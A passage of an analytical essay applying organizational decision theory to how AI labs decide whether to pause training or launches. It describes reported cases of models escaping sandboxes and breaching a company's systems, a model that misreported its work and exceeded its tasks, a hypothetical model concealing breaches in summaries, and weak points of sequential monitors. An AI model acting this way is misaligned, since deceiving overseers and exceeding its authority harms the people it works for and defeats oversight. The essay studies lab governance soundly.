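That changes if training itself could do permanent harm. A model that runs code and has already gone outside its permitted scope might get into systems from which the lab can't remove it, and going back to an earlier copy wouldn't undo that. On the earlier figures, where a pause costs 3 and averts half the loss, and assuming the lab can deal with any later harm by postponing the launch, stopping immediately is worthwhile only if at least about 65% of the expected loss would come before the launch date. Two labs could therefore agree on the chance of misalignment and the size of the loss, but make different decisions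 about whether to stop training because they disagree about when the harm would become permanent.

Adner and Levinthal would doubt that the lab would make the later decision as planned. By launch week, someone will have proposed a new monitor, another round of training, or a narrower release, and the team can present each as a reason to keep going. On their account, the lab is most likely to call off the launch if it decided in advance what result would count as failure.

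Unlike the simple threshold, option theory also predicts that the timing of a launch depends on when the lab expects to learn more. If a good test of the model is due in three weeks, the lab has reason to hold the launch until the result arrives, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Once the lab can't learn more without unreasonable expense or delay, it has no reason to keep waiting and either launches or cancels. So the pause could end even if the estimated danger is the same as when it began.

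## The lab as a set of routines

A lab can't weigh evidence, or wait for more of it, until somebody notices it and passes it on. In a company of thousands of people, whether this happens depends largely on everyday procedures. Allison's Model II attributes most apparent choices to such procedures.

Nobody can handle a large problem alone, so an organization divides it among units, and each unit sees mainly its own part. The units follow standard procedures, because hundreds of people can't work together if each does whatever seems best at the time. Their goals often conflict, and they attend to one goal at a time, as problems arise, without settling the conflict. If something unfamiliar happens, they look for the cause close to the symptom and for a remedy close to what they already do.

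Allison took much of this from the organization theorist Herbert Simon and from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March studied how companies set prices and output. Cyert and March wrote down the rules of thumb that one department of a large store used to set prices. Using only those rules, they predicted about 95% of a sample of ordinary price tags to the penny, without working out which prices would have maximized profit. This is impressive evidence for the model, though pricing is far more routine than deciding whether to pause.

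The discovery of the Soviet missiles in Cuba shows how routines can matter even when a president makes the final choice. On 19 September 1962, the top committee of American intelligence met to consider Cuba. The official estimate that month was that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles there. An agent had seen the back of a missile there on 12 September, but such reports took nine to twelve days to travel, and this one reached CIA headquarters two days after the meeting. Shipping experts had reported that two Soviet ships with large hatches were riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky. But the experts knew the Soviets were short of ships and saw no special significance in it. Refugees constantly reported missiles, and the CIA's file of such reports for 1959, before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons, was five inches thick.

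A spy plane finally photographed the sites on 14 October. Kennedy said afterwards that if the pictures had come a week later, he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently. Each delay had a sensible reason (for example, getting agents' reports out faster would have endangered the agents), but together the delays determined how much time he had to decide.

### Who decides under a safety framework

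Labs now have written routines for some kinds of danger, called safety frameworks. These are published policies that link measured capabilities or risks to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three tracked areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

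| What OpenAI finds | What it has committed to do |
|---|---|
| High capability in one of the three areas | Have security controls during development and safeguards before release |
| Critical capability in one of the three areas | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they must be |
| A tendency to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers | If the model is also High or Critical in one of the three areas, show that the safeguards would still work |
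| A tendency to perform differently in tests | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do |

OpenAI has no separate thresholds for a model's tendencies to undermine safeguards and to perform differently in tests. It calls these Research Categories, which it is still studying. To become a tracked area, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ambiguous evidence of misalignment fits these criteria poorly, because nobody can reliably measure a concealed aim.

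Specialists do the measuring. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. On either account the work is divided by the three tracked areas, and a model that hides its breaches doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

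A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends releasing the model, running more tests or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. By November 2026 a model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and from there to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company "may" take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, so the group probably doesn't see every case.

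Only the Critical threshold stops development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause once a model reaches that level. The framework's wording is narrower. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough, and OpenAI decides what is good enough. OpenAI (2026) kept the framework as its foundation in a May document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In August it said it would revise the framework.

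Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in force in 2025, staff tested models against capability thresholds and wrote up the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

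That change makes the policy less like a routine, because staff can check whether a safeguard exists, but someone senior has to judge whether a lead is significant. The lab in the test case is three months ahead, and two reasonable executives could disagree about whether that counts as significant.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and rash plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests had looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had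 no bad score to support their unease. The company launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

The people in charge did hear the warning. They weighed good results on established measures against a vague complaint and went with the measures. Model II roughly predicts this, but a lab thinking in terms of real options might have launched too, because it can quickly withdraw a chatbot update. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision.

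OpenAI's remedy was partly local, as the routines model would also predict. It began adding tests for sycophancy, which would catch the same fault next time. But it also said that it would let concerns about an AI model's behaviour block a launch even when the scores were good, which goes further than repairing the last failure.

### Which runs had monitors

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on models in use by employees and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on that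 report, points out more bluntly that the models had probed their surroundings increasingly often during training, and that this wasn't well hidden.

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

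The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under it, an unexplained alarm is enough to force a stop, whereas an unexplained worry wasn't enough before the GPT-4o launch. This protection takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test because the engineers already knew what to look for. A better test came in September, when a model in training found an unexpected way onto the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes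 later.

### What Model II predicts

If routines drive the decision, a lab should act quickly on evidence that fits an existing category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion, and tightened its monitoring of Astra in response. The evidence was ambiguous about whether Astra had reached the threshold, but OpenAI had already named that threshold, assigned responsibility for it and listed the consequences of reaching it.

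On this model, evidence that fits no category would wait until someone finds a category for it or a scheduled review comes round. The testers' unease about GPT-4o and the growing number of probes before the Hugging Face breach both fit this prediction, but people studied those cases because they went badly. Outsiders seldom hear when a lab quietly acts on a vague worry, so the full record probably fits the model less well than these cases do.

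The lab would probably respond with procedures it already has. Allison mentions that Tsar Nicholas could order full mobilization in 1914 or none, because his army had no procedure for a partial one. A lab has the same problem if each research team has its own way of shutting down its work, or none. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning would have the alert system pause a dangerous run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Model II predicts more pauses once stopping is this easy, and most of them would probably be short.

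### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Allison also claimed that an organization will do tomorrow almost exactly what it does today. Bendor and Hammond disagree, because simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. The 30-minute rule is a good example. Suppose a lab gets 10 top-priority alerts a week and its staff clear 95% of them in time. It then pauses something about once a fortnight. If a more active model sets off 40 alerts a week, and the overworked staff clear only 80% in time, there are eight pauses a week. Nobody has changed the rule, but the lab's behaviour looks completely different. (The numbers are invented.)

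Predicting a lab's response from a large set of rules is also hard, because several rules may apply at once. Bendor and Hammond compare this with the law, where someone who knows every precedent still can't tell which one a judge will pick. If a model breaks its limits during a run and conceals it, the lab could classify this as a software fault, a security violation or a tendency to undermine safeguards, and each label leads to a different response. If an analyst chooses the label after seeing the response, Model II can explain any response, much as Model I can when the analyst chooses the lab's values after the fact.

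The best reply is that an analyst can often find out in advance which team sees the evidence first and what forms that team has to fill in. The resulting prediction is narrower than Allison's, but it could be shown to be wrong. A sudden pause would then count against the model only if no existing rule called for it.

Bendor and Hammond also object that Allison makes routines look like a source of stupidity. He compared organizations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, while Simon, whose ideas he was using, compared them with real people, who can attend to only one thing at a time. Routines look much better by Simon's comparison. With the 30-minute rule, for example, staff don't have to argue in the middle of the night about whether to stop a run.

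An organization can also be more reliable than any of its parts. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile, so that only one had to succeed. If three independent monitors each catch 90% of real problems and all examine every run, together they miss one problem in a thousand. OpenAI's monitors, however, work in sequence. If each of three stages passes on 90% of real problems, only about 73% reach a person. The later stages reduce false alarms, but they can't find what the first one missed. So whether routines make a lab smarter or less smart than its staff depends a good deal on how it arranges them.

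### When leaders step in

A decision about whether to pause is important enough to reach the chief executive, who can ignore the routine. Bendor and Hammond cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a president who gives an issue enough attention can force officials to offer him other options. This seems to hold for labs too. Anthropic's leaders rewrote their pause commitment, and OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it needed an approach beyond its own framework. Even in normal times, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

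Allison's answer was that leaders can disturb what an organization does but can't control it in detail. They can't override a routine on the basis of evidence that hasn't reached them, and they depend on other people to carry out their orders using methods those people already know. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that during OpenAI's pause in August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to continue their work until the new requirements were met. The leaders could order the pause, but its length depended on how fast engineers could rebuild the systems.

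This answer is persuasive about timing and the available options, but much less so about what leaders choose once they have the evidence, particularly in a company whose chief executive can call the head of research directly. In the Cuban missile crisis, routines gave Kennedy a week to deliberate, but they didn't determine his choice of a blockade.

### The forty runs as a matter of routine

In the test case, the outcome depends on how the flags arrive and how staff classify them. If they arrive evenly over four weeks, whoever is on duty sees one or two a day. The forty runs are worrying mainly as a group, but a rule like OpenAI's deals with one alarm at a time. If a run crossed a critical security boundary, staff would pause that run or the work it belonged to. Leaving something out of a summary isn't a security breach, so a minor breach with a dishonest summary might set off only a low-priority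 alert.

When someone eventually notices the pattern, the reinforcement learning team will probably look at the training environments first, because environments often have faults and the team knows how to repair them. It drops the suspect ones, adds a penalty for incomplete summaries and continues training. If the flags then stop, the team stops looking for other causes. That is right if the environments were at fault, but the flags would also stop if the model had learned to hide its breaches better.

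Under a framework like OpenAI's, the concealment would count as a tendency to undermine safeguards. If the model had already reached High in one of the tracked areas, the lab would have to show that its safeguards worked anyway. That requirement affects the release in eight weeks more than training, and no procedure calls for a six-week stop. So Model II predicts that the lab continues with limits and revisits the issue at the launch review.

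Some facts that would matter a great deal to a rational lab make no difference to one that runs on routines. If the flagged runs came from many unrelated environments, for example, even a rational lab that counted only its own losses would stop. A lab that runs on routines would respond only if that fact put the runs in a different category. But if one of the forty runs had reached the live internet, staff would probably stop that run within the hour, even if they learned nothing new from it about a concealed aim.

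One extra rule could reverse the prediction. If the lab had decided beforehand to halt training whenever more than one in 10,000 runs involved a concealed breach, the same people with the same evidence would halt it, because the forty runs amount to one in 5,000.

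## Safety teams against product teams

Once evidence reaches senior staff, they may disagree about how to respond. In Allison's Model III, the bureaucratic-politics model, they bargain over the response. Allison thought officials fought hard because the issues mattered and each believed the others were missing something, so the bargaining isn't necessarily cynical.

Each player has a job, which brings duties, a staff to keep loyal and daily information about one part of the problem. A player's power comes from bargaining advantages (such as formal authority, expertise and outside supporters), from the skill and willingness to use them, and from how the other players judge all of these. Losing a fight damages a player's reputation, so sensible players avoid fights they expect to lose.

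A dispute reaches a decision through an action channel, such as a launch review, which is a fixed process that determines who takes part, at what stage, and who carries out the result. Deadlines force busy people to consider a question, usually a narrow one such as whether to approve this launch this week. Allison thought this pressure made players argue firmly for one side even when the arguments were split 51 to 49, because people who admit doubt lose to people who sound sure. This puts anyone whose honest estimate of the danger is a probability such as 9.3% at a disadvantage.

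The flight that found the missiles in Cuba was a product of such bargaining. Officials decided on 4 October 1962 to send a spy plane over the west of the island, but no flight succeeded until ten days later. The State Department wanted something less risky, such as drones. The Air Force wanted a pilot in uniform, in case Cuban defences shot the plane down. The CIA considered the flight its own job and had better-equipped planes. Air Force pilots eventually trained to fly the CIA's planes, which neither the Air Force nor the CIA had argued for at first.

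### Where you stand depends on where you sit

This slogan means that an analyst who knows someone's post can often predict which side that person will take. Allison limited the claim to large classes of issues, such as budgets and equipment. One of his examples is the argument over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, in which officials took the sides their posts would suggest. Admiral Arthur Radford called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach.

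The slogan doesn't imply that people are insincere or that nothing else affects their views. Allison also mentions personality, earlier commitments and personal debts. Nor does the slogan predict who will win, which depends on power.

If a lab works this way, people will quote the parts of ambiguous evidence that help their case. Safety staff will tend to read the evidence as a warning, while product staff will tend to see a fault that engineers can fix. The decision will often be a compromise that nobody proposed.

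### Who can stop what

The table gives a rough picture of the players in a lab. The details vary between companies.

| Player | What the job makes urgent | What they can block or trade |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Whether the model is dangerous | Can withhold a favourable assessment, or give one with conditions |
| Research staff | Finishing the training run | Can offer or withhold the engineers who understand the run |
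| Product staff | The launch date and customers | Can accept a later or narrower launch |
| Security staff | Break-ins, leaks and escapes | Can cut a model's access to networks and tools |
| Legal staff | Lawsuits and regulators | Can hold up contracts and public statements |
| Finance staff | Idle chips and late revenue | Can release or refuse money for more safety work |
| Board | The company's survival and purpose | Can replace the chief executive, but relies on managers for information |
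| Investors | The return on their money | Can put conditions on the next round of funding |
| Employees | Their work, pay and conscience | Can leave or speak out |

The chief executive can overrule or dismiss most of these people, but still needs their work and information.

Safety staff have the most power at a launch review, where somebody needs their assessment. They have less during a training run, which continues unless somebody acts to stop it. Model III therefore predicts that labs will postpone releases more readily than they pause training, even when the danger is the same.

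The hierarchy also affects who settles a dispute. Bendor and Hammond describe the political scientist Warner Schilling's argument that conflicts in the American armed forces would have survived proposed reorganizations, but some would have moved up to the top leaders and others down into a single command. Similarly, if safety staff work under the head of product, that person can settle a disagreement about a launch without anyone else hearing of it. If they have a separate boss, the disagreement is more likely to reach the chief executive.

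### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

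The promise gave the team a claim on the chips but no control over them. It set no amount of computing power for any particular year, so the team would have found it hard to prove in any one month that the company had broken the promise. The team's sponsor, Sutskever, was also weaker after he lost his board seat following the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive in November 2023. Details like these matter under Model III. But a rational company that cared less about this research than it had claimed, or came to care less as its products succeeded, might have treated the team in the same way.

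In 2026 resources began to shift back toward safety. OpenAI pledged to invest more in safeguards and alignment after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and Anthropic transferred staff to safety work. OpenAI's new monitoring also gets a lot of computing power, though it isn't research on controlling smarter systems. Its share is probably harder to take away than the Superalignment team's was, because the monitored work can't go ahead without monitoring, which gives research teams a reason to want the monitors to have enough chips.

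### Leaving and speaking out

Employees who disagree with a decision can resign, but until 2024, those who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back the shares and released former employees from the agreements. Later employees could therefore object with less financial risk, whether or not they took part in the company's decisions.

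Staff can also act together without leaving, as employees did in July 2026 with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter lets staff reach executives without going through their own managers, and a long list of signatures gives executives some idea of how many people they could lose. Israel National News reports that in September, Anthropic's leaders called for slower development and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. This sequence fits Model III but is weak evidence that the letter changed anyone's mind, because the Hugging Face breach, also in July, would have worried executives anyway.

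### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision first. OpenAI has often shown new products at the conference.

Much of what outsiders know comes from on-the-record comments by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its scope and authorization, and in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying that anything involving safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely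 high bar" for models it ships to users.

OpenAI still plans to build future GPT-6 models on the base model used for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra поради опасения*, a Bulgarian account of the *Journal*'s story. OpenAI also said that its separate pause in training had not affected GPT-6.1 Astra.

The *Journal* reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. It also reported that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. Jain told the *Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*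 notes that the report didn't identify them.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions no objectors except unnamed researchers who flagged problematic behaviour during testing. These accounts don't say who made the final decision, whether there was a vote, or whether anybody argued for releasing the model, so it is only a guess that a safety team defeated a product team. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it alone, and thinks a private company shouldn't have that responsibility.

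The guess has some support. The model had become less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up when a task became hard. Persistence is valuable to customers, but it may also make a model more likely to go past an obstacle it should have stopped at. Under Model III, product staff would emphasize the benefit and safety staff the risk. Yet Jain, whose job is safety, mentioned both, as someone weighing the whole problem would.

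It is also unclear whether the result was a compromise. Keeping the base model but cancelling the release might have given each side something, but a sensible person deciding alone would do the same, since the fault may lie in the later training.

The bargaining model is more useful for explaining why the decision may have been easy to accept. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, with others on the way. Product staff would have lost one launch but still had other models to sell. Altman had also just endorsed slower development. Releasing a model that had scored poorly on the company's own safety tests would have looked bad, and opponents of the release could have pointed this out.

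Allison found a similar effect in the missile crisis. Republicans attacked Kennedy over Cuba before the 1962 elections, and he responded by publicly promising to act if the Soviet Union installed offensive weapons there. When the missiles turned up, those promises limited his options.

### Evidence from the US Navy

Navy budgets should be an easy test for Model III. The American navy has rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and participants had long described its budgets as a fight among them. In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Rhodes (1994) tested whether the share of procurement money that went to aircraft depended on which community the navy's top officer came from. He used the budgets for 1956 to 1988 and allowed for wars and a long-term trend. Having an aviator or a submariner in charge made no detectable difference. The only clear pattern was a gradual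 fall in the aircraft share.

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor, claimed that he had corrected a bias towards aviation while in charge. But aircraft received an average of 34.5% of the money under him and 35.5% under his three predecessors, and the difference could easily be chance. Under his immediate predecessor, an aviator, the share was lower, at 31.6%. Zumwalt took part in the fight and seems to have been wrong about its effect, so there is good reason to be careful with insiders' stories about labs.

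But Rhodes measured only one kind of result, and a leader might favour his own community in other ways. Rhodes cites a story from John Lehman, a former Navy Secretary, about a submariner in the top job who made sure that 80% of eligible submariners were promoted to captain, compared with about 50% of other officers. A navy budget also differs from a launch, because a safety team might be able to stop a launch with a single bad test result, but nobody can veto a gradual shift in spending that way.

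Rhodes's other finding, which may matter more for labs, is that competing ideas about naval power explained changes in the fleet much better than competing interests did. If most people in a lab share a view of how dangerous AI is, that view may affect the lab's decisions more than the balance of power between departments does.

### Disagreement without rival interests

Many researchers and leaders in labs share the safety staff's worries, as the calls for slower development suggest. This is partly because leaders choose their colleagues. Bendor and Hammond quote Stephen Krasner's point that a president picks senior officials who share his values. A lab's chief executive can do the same.

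People who share goals can still disagree about facts, as two managers in the test case would if they started with different estimates of the danger. Their argument may be as bitter as a fight over a budget, but a good experiment could settle it. Bendor and Hammond cite a suggestion from 1959 that people who disagree only about facts reason together, whereas people with conflicting goals bargain. They add that if persuasion fails, people who share goals might turn to overt politics, probably as a last resort.

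Even if safety staff are consistently more worried than product staff, their jobs may not be the cause. People who already fear misalignment are more likely to apply for safety jobs. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic to do similar work after he left OpenAI, so he remained concerned after changing employers. A better test would be to follow people who move between safety and product jobs and see whether their views change.

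Records of American deliberations during Cold War crises suggest that people's jobs can affect what they know more than what they want. Diplomats were as likely as defence officials to support aggressive military policies. But they talked more about the enemy's politics, which is harder to observe than its weapons, and they expressed more uncertainty. Safety staff may have the same disadvantage, because an AI model's concealed aim is harder to observe than a launch date or a customer's order. An honest safety researcher will therefore often sound less sure than an honest product manager. If Allison is right that people who express doubt lose arguments, safety staff could lose even in a lab where everyone wants the same thing.

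The missile crisis is a fairly weak example of bargaining. Bendor and Hammond find little sign of leaks, vote-trading or splitting the difference in Allison's account of Kennedy's advisers. The Secretary of Defense was relatively cautious at first, although many of his generals wanted to attack. The blockade was the option Kennedy and his closest associates favoured. Bendor and Hammond also complain that Model III includes so many influences, down to each player's personality, that it can explain almost anything.

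Bargaining probably matters more before a question reaches the chief executive than after. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that bureaucratic politics weakens in a crisis, and that it best explains how mid-level career staff behave and how officials draw up the options. In the test case, the chief executive is unlikely to choose a two-day stop to test the suspect environments if whoever draws up the lab's three options leaves it out.

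### Bargaining over six weeks

Suppose the safety team asks for the six-week stop. The researchers running the training blame a few faulty environments and offer to remove them. Product staff will accept more monitoring if the launch date stays the same, and security staff want to take away the model's tools. The lab could settle on a compromise that none of these groups proposed, which is to stop all runs that use tools for two weeks, add monitors and delay the launch by one week.

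Such a compromise can be worse than either choice it replaces. With the earlier figures, a six-week stop has a net benefit of 1.6 for a lab that counts everyone's losses. If the investigation needs at least a month, a two-week stop might cost 1 and avert only 5% of the expected loss of 9.3, or about 0.5. The benefit would be smaller than the cost, so the lab would be better off not stopping at all.

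Model III also predicts that the decision will depend partly on who finds the forty runs, which would make no difference to a single rational actor. Colleagues may dismiss a warning from the safety team as the kind of thing safety teams say. The same warning would be harder to dismiss if it came from the researchers in charge of the training, who have strong reasons to want it to continue. An ally can also change the result. If one of the runs involved an attempt to get past a security control, the security team would have its own reason to support a stop, even if the estimated chance of misalignment stayed at 9.3%.

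The time left before launch also affects the bargaining. With eight weeks left, the safety team can offer to finish its investigation before the launch if the others agree to stop now. A week before the launch, it can no longer offer this, but the company needs its assessment. The team is then more likely to get a postponed release than a pause in training.

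## The chief executive decides

Bargaining between departments matters less if the chief executive can end it. On this view, a lab's response to ambiguous evidence depends mainly on what the chief executive believes, and departments argue to inform or persuade that person.

Stephen Krasner made this case against Allison in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He accepted that officials bargain, but objected to treating the president as one player among several. The president picks and dismisses most of the other players. He also decides who gets to talk to him, and Krasner considered that access the most important action channel in the government. Robert Kennedy's job gave him no claim to a part in the missile crisis, but his brother relied on him anyway. After the United States lost a spy plane on 27 October, the president's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base in Cuba, but the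 president vetoed the strike.

Krasner thought the most important decision came before anyone compared a blockade with an air strike, when Kennedy ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy. Kennedy did so even though he knew the missiles didn't dramatically alter the strategic balance. Allison listed pressures that would have pushed any president the same way, such as the coming elections. Krasner replied that another president could have chosen differently. He may be right, but he infers Kennedy's values largely from Kennedy's choice, which is the weakness Allison found in Model I.

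His reply about the flight that found the missiles is stronger because it rests on dates. Allison blamed the ten-day delay on the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. But a plane set out on 9 October and turned back with engine trouble, and then the weather was bad, so the quarrel explains five days at most. Officials had restricted the flights before that, which looks more like caution than bureaucratic infighting, because new anti-aircraft missiles had made losing a plane more likely and the outcry over a loss might have ended the flights altogether.

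The comparison between a president and a chief executive is imperfect. A chief executive can move chips between teams without asking a legislature, but a board can dismiss a chief executive at any time, while a cabinet ordinarily can't dismiss a president.

### What powerful chief executives do to a firm

When several people have to agree on a decision, their mistakes partly cancel out, but one person's unusually good judgement also counts for less. Firms with powerful chief executives, who can decide alone, should therefore have more extreme results, both good and bad.

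Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this on 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the firm, was the only manager on its board, or held the other top titles as well. They compared the 69 firms whose chief executives were most powerful with the 69 whose chief executives were least powerful. The firms' average monthly share returns, adjusted for market movements, had a standard deviation of 1.4% across the first group and 0.7% across the second. The best and the worst performers were both in the first group.

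Founders made the clearest difference. When a founder was in charge, monthly returns deviated about 18% further from the level expected given the market's movements, even after allowing for the firm's age, size and industry. Holding several titles had no clear effect. Power did not consistently raise or lower average performance, so the study gives no reason to expect a lab with a dominant leader to be more or less careful than others. It does suggest that the most cautious lab and the most reckless one might both have such a leader, though share prices are only indirect evidence about safety decisions.

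*Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) is a much smaller study, based on interviews with every top executive at eight microcomputer companies near San Francisco, the largest of which had 500 employees. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois scored each person's influence over ten kinds of decision from 0 to 10 and reconstructed one major decision at each company. They used "politics" to mean mostly covert tactics, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda or lining up allies before a meeting.

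They found more politics where the chief executive was more powerful. At the four companies with the most politics, the chief executive scored at least 9.1 for power and was at least 2.3 points ahead of the next most powerful person. At the other four, the chief executive scored between 7.5 and 8.9 and was at most 1.3 points ahead.

At a company the study calls Alpha, the president collected information and gave it out piecemeal, so the vice-presidents held "outlaw" meetings without him to share what they knew. The president later said of a decision they had all opposed, "I said 'the hell with it, let's go with the PC interface.'" At another company, Forefront, executives had heated and sometimes insulting arguments, but openly, in meetings. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois concluded that conflict leads to politics only when power is concentrated.

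Evidence from eight companies can't settle the matter, particularly since the researchers formed their conclusions from those same companies. Forefront scored 4.4 for alliances between executives, barely below Alpha's 4.5, so the division between the two groups depends a good deal on the interviews. Causation may also run the other way, if chief executives take more control when their subordinates are already scheming.

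Still, the finding makes this model hard to separate cleanly from bureaucratic politics. An outsider can't infer from secret meetings and rival factions at a lab that bargaining produced the decision. Alpha had both, but the factions were competing for the president's attention and he decided alone. Departments don't necessarily settle things between themselves under a weaker chief executive, either. At Zap, the company with the least dominant chief executive, the team argued openly about how to raise money, failed to agree, and left him to choose.

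A better way to tell the models apart is to look at what happened when the chief executive disagreed with most of the senior staff. If the chief executive usually prevailed, then the chief executive decides, however much politics surrounds the decision. Even this is a matter of degree. *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (Bourgeois and Eisenhardt, 1988), a companion study of four microcomputer firms, found that the successful ones had both a powerful chief executive and a powerful top team.

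### Who can remove the leader

The formal position varies a lot between labs.

| Lab | Who has voting control | Who could replace the person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have a majority at its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's management |
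| OpenAI, since its 2025 restructuring | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the company's board | The company's board |
| Anthropic, once its shares are listed | Its seven founders on most matters, and a trust on most board seats | The company's board |

Zuckerberg and Musk could each order or refuse a pause and keep their jobs. The head of Google DeepMind has a boss who could overrule the decision.

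Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing, creates five classes of common stock. The public can buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders control it jointly, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need two more founders to win a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk.

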